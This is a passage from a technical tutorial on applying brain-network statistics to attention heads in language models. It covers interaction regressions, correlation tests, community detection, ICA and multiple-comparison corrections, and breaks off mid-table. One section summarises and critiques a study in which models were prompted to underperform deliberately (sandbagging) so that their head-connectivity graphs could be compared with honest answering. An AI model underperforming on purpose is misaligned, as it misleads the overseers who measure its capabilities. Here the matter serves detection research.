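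They repeated this in five runs with new prompts and added two controls, whose "on" blocks contained either random words or another set of miscellaneous topics. For each subject, they listed the numbers that were active in at least three of four runs and checked these lists against the remaining run. The best-matching list identified the correct subject in all five cases. No numbers were active this consistently in the random controls, so the lists are unlikely to reflect chance.

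Nencka and colleagues call these lists functional networks, but membership depends only on how each number changes with the subject, so two members need not vary together once the subject is fixed. The subjects also differ in vocabulary, so the lists could just reflect the words in the prompts. In a brain scanner, the alternation helps separate the task from slow drifts in the signal. It is less useful in a language model, which has no such drift if it starts afresh on every prompt.

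A difference in mean between the two conditions can also create false correlations if a researcher pools them, as Cole and colleagues showed with two random series. Neuroscientists prevent this by subtracting each condition's average response before they correlate. *A cortical hierarchy of localized and distributed processes* calls this step critical for avoiding false positives. Computing a separate correlation for each condition has the same effect, because the calculation subtracts that condition's averages.

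Comparing averages can reveal heads that correlations miss. For example, a head that only signals the repeated name in Wang and colleagues' task sentences would have a different average on sentences with three unrelated names.

Taking part in a task does not necessarily strengthen correlations. *Task-evoked activity quenches neural correlations and variability across cortical areas* reports that correlations in the brain fall during tasks. The researchers had removed the average response to each condition, so the averages did not cause the fall. A pair of heads whose correlation drops on task prompts may therefore still be important for the task.

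### A regression with an interaction term

Brain researchers often test for a change in co-variation with a regression that they call psychophysiological interaction. Karl Friston and colleagues proposed it in 1997, and O’Reilly, Woolrich and colleagues (2012), in *Tools of the trade*, describe it as a search for places whose activity is more closely related to a chosen "seed" region in one psychological context than in another. For attention heads, the steps are:

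1. Choose a seed head with readout $x_p$ on prompt $p$ and a target head with readout $y_p$.
2. Set a condition variable $c_p$ to $+\tfrac12$ on task prompts and $-\tfrac12$ on control prompts.
3. Subtract the seed's average over all prompts from $x_p$.
4. Multiply the two to get the interaction term $c_p x_p$.
5. Fit the target's readout to all three:

$$y_p = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_p + \beta_2 x_p + \beta_3\, c_p x_p + \text{residual}_p$$

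The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the change in the target's average activity between conditions at a fixed value of the seed. $\beta_2$ is the slope between seed and target, averaged over the two conditions. $\beta_3$ is the slope on task prompts minus the slope on control prompts, so it measures the change in co-variation.

The regression needs the $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ terms even though only $\beta_3$ is of interest, because the product partly reflects the condition and the seed individually. Suppose two unrelated heads have mean 0 on control prompts and mean 2 on task prompts, with variance 1 in each condition, and the researcher codes the conditions as 0 and 1. The product alone then has a correlation of 0.58 with the target. FSL warns about this error, in which a shared response to the task looks like a change in coupling. When the regression also includes the condition and the seed, $\beta_3$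 is correctly zero.

The coding of the conditions matters for a similar reason. As Di, Reynolds and Biswal (2017), in *Imperfect (de)convolution may introduce spurious psychophysiological interactions and how to avoid it*, point out, if the condition variable is not centred, its constant part adds the seed's own activity to the product. Adding a constant $k$ to $c_p$ gives

$$\beta_2 x_p + \beta_3 (c_p + k)\, x_p = (\beta_2 + k\beta_3)\, x_p + \beta_3\, c_p x_p$$

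If the regression includes the seed, the extra part only changes the coefficient of $x_p$ and does no harm. If the seed is missing, two heads that correlate equally in both conditions can seem to have a task effect.

The regression compares slopes rather than correlations, and a slope depends on which head is the seed. In the six-head example, the interaction coefficients are:

| Seed and target | Slope, task | Slope, control | $\beta_3$ |
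|---|---|---|---|
| A predicts B | 0.72 | 0.5625 | 0.16 |
| A predicts D | 0.36 | 0.5625 | −0.20 |
| D predicts A | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

With A as the seed, the false effect on D is larger than the true effect on B. The false effect arises because a slope is the covariance divided by the seed's variance, and A's variance changes between conditions while D's does not. If A is in an earlier layer than D, a researcher would naturally choose A as the seed and get the wrong answer. Adding both length and its product with the condition to the regression corrects this. The product is needed because, when A predicts B, the coefficient of length is 0.26 on task prompts and 0.6 on control prompts. With both terms, $\beta_3$ is 0.5625 for A and B and 0 for A and D.

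Neuroscientists disagree about what such a result shows. *Network Dynamics of Attention During a Naturalistic Behavioral Paradigm* uses the regression to measure effective connectivity, the influence of one region on another. *Reliability of Fronto–Amygdala Coupling during Emotional Face Processing* states that the regression supports no conclusion about direction or about whether a connection is direct. The more cautious reading is right for attention heads, because the six-head example produces an interaction between A and B whether or not either affects the other.

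With several controls, each condition can have its own average and slope. *fMRI signals of pattern separation in the neocortex and hippocampus* uses this generalized form and reports that it fits the data better. The researcher could then compare the slope on task prompts with the slope under each control separately to see whether an effect depends on one unusual control.

### Testing whether two correlations differ

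A difference between two measured correlations may be due to chance. For single-number readouts and separate sets of prompts, the usual check is Fisher's test. It applies the same transformation that Huang and colleagues use for link weights:

$$z = \frac{\tfrac12 \log\frac{1 + r_1}{1 - r_1} - \tfrac12 \log\frac{1 + r_2}{1 - r_2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1 - 3} + \frac{1}{n_2 - 3}}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations in the two conditions, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of independent prompts. A value of $z$ beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level for a single pair of heads.

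With 200 prompts per condition, the transformed correlations for A and B are 0.908 and 0.636, and the standard error of their difference is 0.101, so $z$ is about 2.7. After the researcher removes length from both readouts, the correlations are 0.5625 and 0, and $z$ rises to about 6.3. (Each $n - 3$ becomes $n - 4$ because of the extra variable.) Only the larger $z$ would remain significant after a strict correction for testing every pair of heads in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

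More prompts don't help if the comparison is flawed. The false change between A and D gives a $z$ of −1.1 with 200 prompts per condition and −2.4 with 1,000. A large study that compares raw correlations will therefore tend to find more of these false changes.

Small effects also take many prompts to detect. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on another differed by about 0.013 between Mohapatra and Bassett's two questions. If that difference appeared unchanged in a correlation close to zero, a researcher would need roughly 45,000 independent prompts per condition for an even chance of a significant result. Shifting the head's output and measuring the response is far more efficient for effects this small.

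### Paired prompts

Fisher's test assumes that the two correlations come from independent sets of prompts. Good controls usually break this assumption, because each control prompt is a modified version of a task prompt. If the sample happens to contain a few very long texts, they raise the correlation between A and B in both conditions. Part of this sampling error cancels when the researcher subtracts one correlation from the other, but the formula does not account for this.

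Let $c$ be the correlation between the sampling errors of the two transformed correlations. For $n$ pairs of prompts, the standard error of the difference is then approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2(1 - c)}{n - 3}}$$

Suppose that both prompts in a pair have the same length and give each head the same noise, so that only the task feature differs. For Gaussian readouts, $c$ is then 0.79 for heads A and B. With 200 pairs, the standard error falls from 0.101 to 0.046 and $z$ rises from 2.7 to 5.9, although the correlations don't change. Real pairs will probably differ in more ways and reduce the standard error less.

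Ignoring the pairing usually makes the test too cautious, but it makes the test too lenient when $c$ is negative. This could happen if one head of a pair reversed its response between the conditions, so that the two errors tended to have opposite signs.

Researchers can avoid estimating $c$ by resampling whole pairs with replacement and recomputing the difference each time. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Mohapatra and Bassett do something similar for their measures of influence, drawing 10,000 resamples of groups of prompts that use the same names in the diagrams.

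An alternative to Fisher's test is to swap the task and control labels within a random half of the pairs, recompute the difference, and repeat this many times. If the task has no effect, the real difference should be similar to those from the swapped data. Before swapping, each head's readouts need the same mean and variance in both conditions, because changes in those could also affect the result. Swapping also works for canonical correlation and CKA, for which Fisher's test is unsuitable.

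### Honest and deliberately poor answers

In a large study of sandbagging, Niyigaba and colleagues compared whole graphs of attention heads between two conditions. They ran four models on the same 400 multiple-choice questions, with the model answering honestly in one condition and deliberately underperforming in the other. In each condition, they linked the 25% of head pairs that co-varied most strongly.

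They sorted the heads into groups using 400 other questions, which the models answered honestly, and kept these groups for both conditions. If they had instead fitted the groups to the honest graph that they later measured, the groups would have matched chance patterns in that graph and made its links look more concentrated.

For each head, the researchers counted the links to other heads in its group and divided by the number of other heads in the model. They averaged this share over all heads and repeated the analysis with four grouping methods (Louvain, Leiden, Infomap and spectral clustering). When the models underperformed, the average fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points in all 16 combinations of model and method. Paraphrasing the honest prompt changed the average by at most 0.24 points.

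They also tried five more prompts on two of the models. These gave the model a persona such as a teacher, described the question as part of a practice quiz, asked it to compare the options carefully, asked for a random answer, or told it not to answer. The table shows the range of changes across the four grouping methods, in percentage points.

| Model | Deliberate underperformance | Honest paraphrase | Five further prompts |
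|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | −1.66 to −1.08 | −0.24 to −0.13 | −0.18 to −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.70 to −0.31 | −0.08 to −0.05 | −0.13 to +0.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.27 to −0.69 | −0.03 to +0.02 | Not reported |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.55 to −0.50 | +0.09 to +0.12 | Not reported |

The falls are small in percentage points but larger relative to the starting values, which are also small. In Mistral-24B with the Louvain method, the average head was linked to 7.0% of the other heads in its group when the model was honest and 5.9% when it underperformed. Across all 16 combinations, the relative fall was between 6% and 18%.

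Ordinary changes in wording are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The prompts that ask for random answers or refusals are the most useful controls because they also stop the model from just giving the best answer. But they cover only two models, and their effect depends on how closely the models followed the instructions. The 16 comparisons provide only four independent cases, because the four methods analyze the same graphs for each model.

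Both graphs contain exactly 25% of all possible links, so the fall in links within groups is matched by an equal rise between groups and doesn't mean that the heads became less connected overall. In the Mistral example, the share of links that lie within groups fell from 28% to 24%. This could happen even if co-variation within groups became stronger, as long as co-variation between groups grew more. Comparing the link weights before keeping the strongest quarter would show whether co-variation within groups strengthened or weakened.

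Fitting the groups on honest answers also gives the honest condition an advantage. Heads might form equally tight groups with different members during underperformance, and links within the new groups would count as links between the old ones. Neither separate questions nor the paraphrase prevents this, because the model is still answering honestly. Fitting the groups on underperforming answers and measuring both conditions again would help show whether this happened. If the honest graph then has fewer links within groups, the heads have regrouped. If the underperforming graph still has fewer, its links are probably more spread out in general.

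Niyigaba and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't establish a causal relationship between the graphs and underperformance. The models' answers also differ between the conditions, and balancing the questions by correct letter doesn't balance the letters that an underperforming model chooses. If a model mostly chooses one or two letters when it underperforms, heads that help produce the answer would vary less from question to question, and their correlations could change for that reason alone. Recording the chosen letter and subtracting that letter's average from each readout would test this.

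## Sorting heads into groups

The link weights form a table with one row and one column per head. A researcher turns this table into groups by choosing which links to keep and which grouping algorithm to use. Both choices affect which heads are grouped together.

### Which links to keep

Keeping every link uses all the measurements, but many weak links can outweigh a few strong ones. In the six-head example, heads A, B and C correlate with each other at 0.72, and all other pairs correlate at 0.36 because of prompt length. The three links among A, B and C add up to 2.16, while their nine links to D, E and F add up to 3.24. If the researcher keeps only the three strongest links, A, B and C stand out as a group.

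A researcher can drop weak links with a fixed cutoff, such as a correlation of 0.5. But anything that raises all correlations, such as a wider range of prompt lengths, adds links throughout the graph. The alternative is to fix the graph's density by keeping a set share of the strongest links. In GPT-2 small, keeping the strongest 25% of the 10,296 head pairs leaves 2,574 links, or about 36 per head. Graphs of equal density are easier to compare, but the number of links no longer depends on how strongly the heads co-vary, so a model whose heads were completely unrelated would also get 2,574 links.

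All graphs in a comparison should use the same rule for rescaling weights and dropping links. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for head graphs from several models, and treats the resulting graph measures only as auxiliary evidence.

A fixed density can also leave some heads without links. A block of 73 strongly correlated heads has 2,628 pairs, enough to use up all 2,574 links and leave GPT-2 small's other 71 heads with none. Idle heads that attend mostly to the first token at the same time could form such a block. Grouping algorithms put each unlinked head in its own community.

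Niyigaba and colleagues avoid this with a second graph, used only to assign heads to communities. It links two heads if either is among the other's $k$ most similar heads, so every head has neighbours. They then count links within communities on the original 25% graph. The drawback is that the second graph also links heads that co-vary with no others. A head whose strongest correlation is 0.05 still joins a community, so it helps to report this value for each member.

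### Negative correlations

Pearson, Spearman and partial correlations can be negative, but most grouping algorithms expect positive weights, so the researcher has to change either the weights or the algorithm.

Setting negative correlations to zero makes sense for output lengths, where a negative value usually means two heads are active on different prompts. It makes less sense for a signed readout, such as how much a head raises the logit of the correct name. A name mover and a negative name mover could have a strong negative correlation even though both belong to the same circuit. Taking absolute values would keep that link, but it would also link a head active on code to a head active on prose. Some algorithms accept signed weights and favour groups with positive links within them and negative links between them, which would separate the two kinds of name mover.

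### Modularity

Many algorithms look for the grouping with the highest modularity, a score that Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan proposed in 2004. It is the share of link weight that lies within groups, minus the share one would expect if the links were random but every head kept its total link weight. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies this weighted form to GPT-2's heads:

$$Q = \sum_{g} \sum_{i,j \in g} \left( \frac{w_{ij}}{2W} - \frac{k_i}{2W} \cdot \frac{k_j}{2W} \right)$$

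Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between heads $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total weight of head $i$'s links, and $W$ is the total weight of all links. The sums run over every group $g$ and every pair of heads in it. The expected weight of the link between $i$ and $j$ is $k_i k_j / 2W$.

Suppose heads 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, heads 4, 5 and 6 are too, and one more link joins head 3 to head 4. There are 7 links, each with weight 1. If each triangle is a group, 6 of the 7 links lie within groups. The 7 links have 14 ends, and each triangle has 7 of them, so the expected share is $(7/14)^2 + (7/14)^2 = 1/2$. The modularity is therefore $6/7 - 1/2 = 5/14$, or about 0.36. Other groupings score lower:

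| Groups | Share of links within groups | Expected share | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each head alone | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

Modularity can fail when the researcher keeps all the weights. In the example with prompt length, the weight between any two of A, B and C is 0.72, and its expected value is 0.49. The weight between one of these heads and one of D, E and F is 0.36, with 0.35 expected, and the weight between any two of D, E and F is 0.36, with 0.25 expected. Every weight is higher than expected, so the grouping with the highest modularity puts all six heads together and hides the link between A, B and C.

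### What each algorithm looks for

There are 203 ways to group six heads, and 144 heads have far too many possible groupings to check them all. Algorithms therefore search for a good grouping step by step, and the definition of "good" varies between algorithms.

| Algorithm | What it looks for | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|
| Louvain | High modularity | Resolution |
| Leiden | High modularity, with every group connected inside | Resolution |
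| Infomap | Groups that a random walk along the links rarely leaves | Usually nothing |
| Spectral clustering | A division that cuts little link weight without creating very small groups | Number of groups |
| Hierarchical clustering | Heads at a small distance from each other | Distance at which to stop merging |

Louvain starts with each head in its own group. It moves one head at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises modularity the most, until no move helps. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process, which lets whole groups merge. Sometimes a head that connected two parts of a group moves away, and the disconnected parts stay in the same group. Vincent Traag and colleagues designed Leiden in 2019 to prevent this by checking and splitting groups before merging them.

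Infomap follows an imaginary walker who picks a random link at each step, with stronger links more likely. In the two-triangle graph, the walker crosses between triangles on only one step in seven. The method suits networks in which something travels along the links. A correlation between two heads doesn't mean anything passes between them, so here the walk is only a way to find dense regions.

Spectral clustering looks for a grouping with a small normalized cut, which is the sum, over all groups, of the link weight leaving the group divided by the total link weight of its heads. Separating the triangles gives $1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29$, while separating heads 1 and 2 from the rest gives $2/4 + 2/10 = 0.70$. Because the exact minimum is hard to find, the method uses the graph's eigenvectors to give each head coordinates, then groups heads that lie close together.

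Hierarchical clustering usually converts a correlation $r$ into a distance, $1 - r$, and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Average linkage defines the distance between two groups as the average over all pairs of heads with one head in each, so two heads in the same group can be quite dissimilar. For example, if heads P and Q correlate at 0.8, and R correlates at 0.7 with P and 0.35 with Q, R's average distance to the pair is 0.475. If the maximum distance for merging is 0.5, R joins the group despite its weak correlation with Q.

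### Small groups that merge

Modularity tends to miss small groups in large graphs, a weakness called the resolution limit. Merging two groups raises modularity if the number of links between them exceeds the expected number, $d_1 d_2 / 2W$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ count the link ends in each group and $W$ counts the links in the whole graph. For the two triangles, the expected number is $49/2W$. In their own graph with 7 links, this is 3.5, so the single link between them is not enough. If the same six heads are part of a larger graph, $W$ also includes links far from the triangles. Once $W$ reaches 25, the expected number falls below 1 and merging the triangles raises modularity.

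In a denser head graph, groups merge even if their links to each other are only slightly denser than average. If a graph of GPT-2 small's heads has 2,574 links, and the three name movers and four S-inhibition heads each have the average number, the expected number of links between the two classes is 2.98. Three of the 12 possible links would therefore be enough to merge them. These classes work together, so merging them could be reasonable, but two unrelated groups could merge just as easily.

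To find smaller groups, researchers multiply the expected weight by a resolution parameter $\gamma$ greater than 1. This can rescue A, B and C in the graph that keeps all weights:

| Resolution | Best grouping |
|---|---|
| Below 1.03 | All six heads together |
| 1.03 to 1.44 | A, B, C and D, E, F |
| 1.44 to 1.47 | A, B, C, with D, E and F each alone |
| Above 1.47 | Each head alone |

Only a very narrow range of resolutions isolates the three heads that share the task feature, and a researcher who didn't already know the answer would have little reason to choose it. Groups that persist over a wide range are more convincing, but here D, E and F do so even though they share only prompt length. Removing the effect of length before grouping the heads works better than adjusting the resolution.

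### Why repeated runs differ

Louvain visits the heads in random order, and an early move can affect all later ones. Many different groupings also have nearly the same modularity, so separate runs often produce different results.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures how much the Louvain algorithm's groupings of GPT-2's 144 heads vary between runs. The links in its graph represent channels through which one head can send information to another, not co-variation, but the algorithm works the same way. In the first of ten runs, Louvain divided the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. Over all ten runs, modularity varied only from 0.264 to 0.285. The adjusted Rand index between the first grouping and the others (1 is perfect agreement) averaged 0.84 but fell as low as 0.67.

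All five heads that the paper counts as induction heads were in the same community every time, together with name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Name mover 10.0 was never in that community, although it copies names in the same way. This stable grouping therefore doesn't match the heads' known functions.

Brain researchers commonly combine many runs. *Modular Segregation of Structural Brain Networks Supports the Development of Executive Function* (2016) uses an agreement matrix, which records how often each pair of nodes falls in the same group. The study subtracts the agreement expected from shuffled labels, then groups the resulting matrix to obtain a stable consensus. One can also combine runs with different resolutions, as Bhandari, Chen and Gao did for groups of weight matrices in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025).

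A consensus across runs removes only the randomness of the algorithm. Every run uses the same link weights, so if the weights reflect a quirk of the prompts, all the runs may agree on the wrong groups. Resampling the prompts and recomputing the weights before each run would show how much the groups depend on the choice of prompts.

### When a head belongs to several groups

The algorithms above normally put each head in exactly one group. This poorly suits heads with more than one role, such as GPT-2 small's induction heads, whose output can supply the next word in one task and indicate a name's position in another. Suppose head A follows one signal, head C follows an unrelated one, and head B follows the sum of both. B correlates at 0.71 with both A and C, which don't correlate with each other. Any grouping that separates A from C must also separate B from at least one of them.

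Independent component analysis (ICA) allows B to belong to both groups. It treats the readout of head $h$ on prompt $p$ as a weighted sum of hidden signals:

$$x_{p,h} = \sum_k s_{p,k}\, a_{k,h}$$

Here $s_{p,k}$ is the strength of signal $k$ on prompt $p$, and $a_{k,h}$ is how strongly head $h$ follows that signal. Group $k$ contains all heads for which $a_{k,h}$ is large.

The method first centres the readouts and transforms them into uncorrelated signals with equal variance. Many sets of signals meet this condition, so ICA picks the set whose distributions are furthest from a Gaussian bell curve. It does this because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. If the original signals are Gaussian, the method can't recover them.

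Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied ICA to the MLPs of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of each MLP's output, and GPT-2 has 9,216 of them. The inputs were news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematics problems and code. They derived ten template networks from 100 samples of each type, then ran ICA separately on 100 further samples.

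They counted a network as a match if the neurons it shared with a template made up more than 20% of the neurons in the two combined. Two networks of 30 neurons each would need to share at least 11. Across all templates and types of text, there were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks are too few. The result could also mean that the networks in larger models don't recur reliably.

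Some of the networks clearly matter for accuracy. After training GPT-2 to sort news by topic, the researchers switched off one network at a time, each with 15 to 72 neurons. Switching off any one of four networks reduced accuracy from 86.1% to between 57% and 70%, while switching off any one of the other six lowered it by at most about 2 points. Switching off a random 15% of neurons lowered it by only 1.3 points, but those neurons may have had much smaller outputs than the ones ICA selected. In Qwen, removing all ten networks reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero on all seven tasks and left the model unable to write coherent answers, which points to general damage rather than the loss of a specific function.

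Liu and colleagues did not study attention heads, but their method needs only a table of readouts and would work on heads too. A 7-billion-parameter model can have several hundred thousand MLP neurons, so a follow-up, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), had to run ICA on each layer separately and could not find groups that span layers. In a model with a few thousand heads, ICA can cover all layers together. The follow-up also rescales every neuron to the same variance, which for heads could exaggerate tiny fluctuations, as ordinary correlation can.

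The follow-up uses spatial ICA, which treats each unit as an observation and finds independent patterns of membership. GPT-2 small's 144 heads would provide few observations, so treating each prompt as an observation is probably better for heads. Either way, the researcher has to choose the number of components.

ICA could partly separate a common driver from a task feature even if nobody recorded either. In the six-head example, it might return one component that contains all six heads and follows prompt length, and another that contains A, B and C and follows the task feature. Both components would still be responses to the input.

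### Heads that can share their attention

Grouping heads can help avoid calculating the same thing twice. Agarwal, Acun and colleagues (2024) found in *CHAI* that many heads in a layer of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, give similar attention to each token. In one layer, the 32 heads formed three clusters with correlations above 0.95. Correlations were low in the first layer and higher in later ones.

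Their method, Clustered Head Attention, works as follows:

1. Once per model, the researchers run 1,024 text samples and choose a number of clusters for each layer, at the point where adding more clusters barely improves the fit.
2. For each new prompt, the model processes the first five tokens normally. K-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest cluster centre, then groups the heads in each layer by their attention scores.
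3. From then on, the model calculates attention for only one head per cluster, and the others reuse it. Every head keeps its own values.

The model produced its first token up to 1.73 times faster on 2,048-token prompts. The effect on accuracy depended on how much the heads shared. The table shows results for PIQA, which tests physical common sense with two options per question, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

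| What heads in a cluster share | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.8% | 47.5% |
| Attention only | 77.8% | 47.0% |
| Attention and values | 61.9% | 41.3% |

The attention patterns of heads in a cluster are therefore interchangeable, but the information the heads move is much less so. The clusters also depend on the prompt. Using the same clusters for all prompts lowered the PIQA score by 4.0 points, compared with 2.0 points when new clusters were computed for each prompt.

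Attention sinks may explain many of the high correlations. Suppose two heads each put 90% of their attention on the first of 100 tokens and the remaining 10% on one other token, which differs between the heads. Their attention patterns correlate at 0.99, even though the heads take information from different places. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of several LLaMA-7B heads that attend mainly to the first token. They also found that one or two clusters often contain most of a layer's heads, as one would expect if many heads are idle at the same time.

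### Heads with similar attention profiles

Two studies from 2026 grouped heads across a whole model instead of within each layer. In *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2, an image model from Meta that divides each picture into patches. They ran the small version, which has 72 heads in 12 layers, on 50,000 images. For each head and image, they recorded the largest attention weight from the model's summary token to any patch. They then correlated these weights between heads and applied spectral clustering.

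Two clusters mostly separated the first eight layers from the last four. There were a few exceptions, such as head 3 of layer 11, which resembled heads in much earlier layers. Adding more clusters mainly separated the final two or three layers from the rest. The researchers describe heads in the same cluster as functionally analogous, but the largest weight doesn't show which patch a head attends to. Two heads could correlate because both attend sharply whenever a picture contains one prominent object. The researchers' pruning method learns separately from the clustering which heads to keep, so it doesn't test whether heads in the same cluster can replace each other.

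Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, gave sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" to 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and asked for the next word. The sequences followed eight patterns, each with seven visible words, so each head had a profile of 56 average attention values. They subtracted each position's average so a general preference for, say, the last word had no effect. In each model, they took the 20 heads whose outputs most resembled human brain recordings from the same task and grouped them by average linkage, with a distance limit of 0.5.

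Sorting the heads this way gave 3 to 13 clusters per model. In Llama-3.1-70B, the first model studied, one cluster attended mainly to the word that appeared only once (the novelty cluster) and another to repeated words (the repetition cluster). Among the three largest clusters in each model, there was one similar to the novelty cluster in all 17 models and one similar to the repetition cluster in 13. Finding a novelty-like cluster in every model is less surprising given that, on average, 47% of a model's heads had a novelty-like profile. A random choice of 20 heads would typically include about nine of them.

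Heads with similar profiles don't necessarily share a function, as the researchers point out. Switching off heads in order of similarity to the novelty profile usually lowered accuracy less than switching off random heads, while switching off repetition-like heads lowered it more. But the random heads came from different layers, which seems to matter a lot. In Llama-3.1-70B, switching off 130 repetition-like heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, while switching off 130 novelty-like heads from similar layers lowered it by 15.

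### Groups that only reproduce the layers

Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, so a grouping algorithm may divide the model by depth. Algorithms that maximise modularity, such as Louvain, can add to the problem. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) explains that modularity compares links with a random network in which any two nodes could connect, whereas the weights in a layered network connect only neighbouring layers. In small networks, Louvain therefore split real modules and grouped neurons around a single layer of weights. A co-variation graph can link any two heads, so it avoids this mismatch, but modularity still doesn't account for the extra similarity of heads in the same layer.

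Heads in nearby layers can still form a functional module. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are all in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. The question is whether the groups contain any information beyond the heads' layers.

One way to test whether the groups follow the layers is to count the pairs of heads from the same layer that fall in the same group and compare that count with the number expected by chance. This is better than calculating the adjusted Rand index between the groups and the layers, which can be misleadingly low. Suppose an algorithm divides GPT-2 small's 12 layers into three groups of four complete layers. A head's layer then determines its group, but the index is only 0.29 because each group combines several layers. All 792 same-layer pairs lie within groups, compared with about 260 if the group labels were shuffled. *Modular Segregation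 of Structural Brain Networks* uses a similar comparison, the z-score of the Rand coefficient, to measure how closely its groups match a known division of the brain.

If the groups follow the layers closely, the researcher can correct for depth and group the heads again. Modularity allows this because one can replace its expected weight with another one. *A positive mood, a flexible brain* (2016) describes this general form, with an expected weight $P_{ij}$ for each pair:

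$$Q = \frac{1}{2W} \sum_{g} \sum_{i,j \in g} \left( w_{ij} - P_{ij} \right)$$

For heads, $P_{ij}$ could be the average weight of all links between the layer of head $i$ and the layer of head $j$. If two heads in one layer correlate at 0.6 and the average for that layer is 0.5, their link counts as 0.1. If two heads six layers apart correlate at 0.4 and the average for those layers is 0.1, their link counts as 0.3, which makes it stronger than the link within one layer. The correction can also remove too much. A module that includes most of the heads in two layers would raise the average for those layers, so subtracting the average would remove part of the module's own link weight.

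## Checking the groups against chance

A grouping algorithm returns communities from any graph, even one built from noise. A researcher therefore has to test whether chance could have produced the links between pairs of heads, and whether it could have arranged those links into what look like groups.

### Thousands of tests at once

GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Even if no two heads were related, testing every pair at the 5% level would flag about 515 pairs. The same problem occurs in brain imaging, where Zalesky, Cocchi and colleagues (2012) expect about 200 false positives in a network of 90 regions and 4,005 connections.

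The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false link below 5%. For GPT-2 small, a pair then needs a $z$ of about 4.6 instead of 1.96. In the six-head example, with 200 prompts per condition, the change in correlation between heads A and B from control to task prompts had a $z$ of about 2.7, or about 6.3 after prompt length was removed. If these were two of GPT-2 small's heads, only the second result would pass. About 70 unrelated pairs in that model would reach 2.7 by chance. The first result would fail even if the six heads were the whole model, since their 15 pairs require a $z$ of 2.9.

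The threshold rises slowly with the size of the model. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and needs a $z$ of about 5.3, so detecting the same correlation takes only about 36% more prompts.

Shuffling the data can replace the formula for $z$, but a p-value small enough to pass Bonferroni would take more than 200,000 shuffles. A thousand shuffles are enough to set a single threshold for every pair. The strongest link anywhere in the model is recorded after each shuffle, and the threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This method also accounts for the dependence between links that share a head.

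Avoiding even a single false link is often stricter than necessary, because a few false links rarely change a community of 20 heads. False-discovery control instead limits the expected share of false links among those that pass. In the usual procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, the researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

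$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

The $k$ pairs with the smallest p-values then pass, and on average at most a share $q$ of them are false. This guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, which may not hold exactly for links that share heads. With $q$ at 5% and 1,000 passing links in GPT-2 small, the threshold is a $z$ of about 2.8, and up to 50 of the links are probably false. Whether a pair passes now depends on the other pairs, so the raw $z$ of 2.7 for A and B would pass only if about 1,500 pairs passed in total.

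A significant link can be very weak. With 10,000 independent prompts, a correlation of 0.05 has a $z$ of 5 and remains significant after Bonferroni correction. Most heads share some influence from the text, so a graph of all significant links will tend to connect most pairs of heads as the number of prompts grows.

### Testing connected links together

Weak links are better evidence when they connect the same few heads than when they are scattered over the model. Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore (2010), in *Network-based statistic*, built a test on this idea for comparing brain networks. For heads and paired prompts, it would work as follows:

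1. Calculate $z$ for the change in each pair's correlation between task and control prompts.
2. Keep the pairs beyond a chosen threshold, such as 3.1.
3. Find the components, which are sets of heads that these links connect directly or through other heads, and count the links in each.
4. Swap the task and control labels within a random half of the prompt pairs, repeat the first three steps, and record the size of the largest component. Do this thousands of times.
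5. Take the share of swaps that produced a component at least as large as the real one. This is the real component's p-value.

Suppose the task changes all 190 correlations among 20 heads, and each change has an expected $z$ of 2.7. With sampling noise, only about six of these changes would pass a Bonferroni correction. But about 65 would have a $z$ above 3.1 and form one large component, while the rest of the model would contribute about 20 scattered links.

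The test would not detect A, B and C on their own. To include links with a $z$ of 2.7, the researcher would have to lower the threshold to about that value, which would also let in roughly 70 chance links, or one for every two heads. At about this density, random links start to join into large components, so three real links would not stand out.

In a simulation with 82 brain regions, Zalesky and colleagues set their test and false-discovery control so that each wrongly included 0.6% of the unaffected links. Their test found 90% of the affected links, and false-discovery control found 70%. A drawback of their test is that it shows significance only for the component as a whole, not for any particular link in it. In the example with 20 heads, about five outside heads would probably join the component through chance links.

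### What each null model can rule out

How informative a test is depends on its null model, because the same head graph can look highly significant against one and ordinary against another.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a significant result means |
|---|---|---|
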